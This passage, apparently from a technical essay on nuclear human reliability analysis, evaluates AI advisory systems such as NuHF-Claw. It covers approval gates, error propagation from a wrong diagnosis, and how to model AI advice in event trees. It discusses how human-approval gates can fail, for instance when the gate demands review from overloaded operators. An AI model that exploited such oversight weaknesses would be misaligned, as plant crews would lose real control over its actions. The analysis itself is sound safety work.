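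The failures can also be linked, because every later step depends on the first diagnosis, although Xiao and colleagues argue that dividing the work among separate agents isolates hallucinations. If the neural network misidentifies the event, the system retrieves the wrong procedure and then estimates how reliably the operator will carry it out. The estimated HEP could be very low even though the operator is about to carry out the wrong procedure.

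The approval rule has another weakness: the gate demands approval when it detects overload, which is when the operator is least able to review a suggestion. Suppose 2% of the suggestions are wrong. An operator with a normal workload approves 30% of the wrong ones, and an overloaded operator approves 60%:

| Arrangement | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|
| No approval needed | 2.0% |
| Approval by an operator with a normal workload | 0.6% |
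| Approval by an overloaded operator | 1.2% |

Approval still helps an overloaded operator, but an analyst who used the normal figure would overstate the protection by a factor of two. Bye's question of whether there can be human oversight without human insight applies here, because the gate can require a click without ensuring that the operator understands the suggestion.

An analyst also could not copy the system's own HEP directly into a PRA, because that estimate determines what the software may do, which changes the operator's task and therefore the HEP. The analyst would need a separate HEP for each setting of the gate and the probability of each setting. The risk agent can also take up to two and a half minutes to assess a complex scenario. That delay matters little over a three-hour tube rupture but could matter a great deal in a fast transient.

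The evidence so far concerns the parts of the system. Xiao and colleagues used a gas-cooled reactor simulator and shutdown procedures, and report that the predicted times closely matched recordings of participants' cursor movements. They mention three graduate students in one place and six participants in another. Six better fits the reported 20 to 40 minutes per person and about three hours of data.

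The participants circled each intended action on a paper card and crossed it off afterwards, which Xiao and colleagues credit with eliminating errors of omission. They report no case of the gate stopping a wrong suggestion and no comparison of error rates with and without the system. Their results therefore support the timing model better than the claim that the gate stops unsafe advice.

### Criteria for choosing a model

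**Authority to act.** If the software can change the plant without the crew's approval, even if they have a chance to object first, its action needs a separate branch. This applies at level 6 and above on the automation scale. At level 5, where the crew must approve each action, the choice depends on the remaining criteria.

An advisor that can be wrong while every instrument and display works can fail independently of them. Whether this failure needs a branch depends on its probability, which is the most that wrong advice can add to the HEP. If that probability were 1 in 100,000, the analyst could leave the failure out of a tube rupture calculation with an HEP of 0.0086. At 2%, wrong advice could add up to 0.02, more than twice that HEP.

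If the advice depends on what the crew tells the software, the tree should start with the crew's initial diagnosis. Suppose a fixed list is right 98% of the time, but a conversational advisor is right only 60% of the time after an operator mentions a wrong idea. If crews follow half of the correct advice, they would correct 49% of their wrong diagnoses with the list and 30% with the advisor. A tree that started with the advice would miss this difference.

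Applied to different systems, these three criteria give:

| System | Treatment in the HRA |
|---|---|
| Alarm display with fixed, tested rules | PIF |
| Ranked list of diagnoses from a trained model | Branch for the advice, then the crew's response |
| Conversational advisor | Crew's first diagnosis, then the advice, then the response |
| Automatic sequence with a veto | Branches for the software's action and for takeover |
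| NuHF-Claw | Branches for the diagnosis, the gate's setting and the operator's approval |

To model the advisor as a separate branch, the analyst needs to know how often its advice is wrong and how often crews follow wrong advice. If no crew trials have measured how often crews follow it, the analyst can still give a range for the HEP. For the advisor that is wrong in 2% of ruptures, the HEP is 0.002 if crews never follow wrong advice and 0.022 if they always do. An interface weight would require the same missing information, and as a single number it would not show the uncertainty.

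Nuclear AI Wiki proposes both a new performance-influencing factor (PIF) and an event-tree branch for whether the AI's recommendation is correct. An analyst should use only one, because if the tree already separates correct advice from incorrect advice, a PIF weight for incorrect advice would count its effect twice.

When the range is too wide to be useful, analysts can turn to Shin and Kim (2026), who argue that as automation increases, analysts should move from calculating HEPs to identifying unsafe control actions. These are commands that are dangerous in a particular situation. In a tube rupture, they would include failing to close the valves of the leaking generator, closing those of an intact one, and closing the right valves too late. The list is the same whether the crew or the software gives the command, so the analyst does not have to decide first whether the advisor is an interface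 or an agent.

Such a list can guide the design of alarms, interlocks and training, but it contains no probabilities, so a PRA would need to get them from another source. Bye and colleagues describe HAZCADS, a method from the US Electric Power Research Institute that combines this kind of hazard analysis with fault trees. An analyst could use the hazard analysis to find the unsafe commands, then collect crew data for those that contribute most to the plant's risk.
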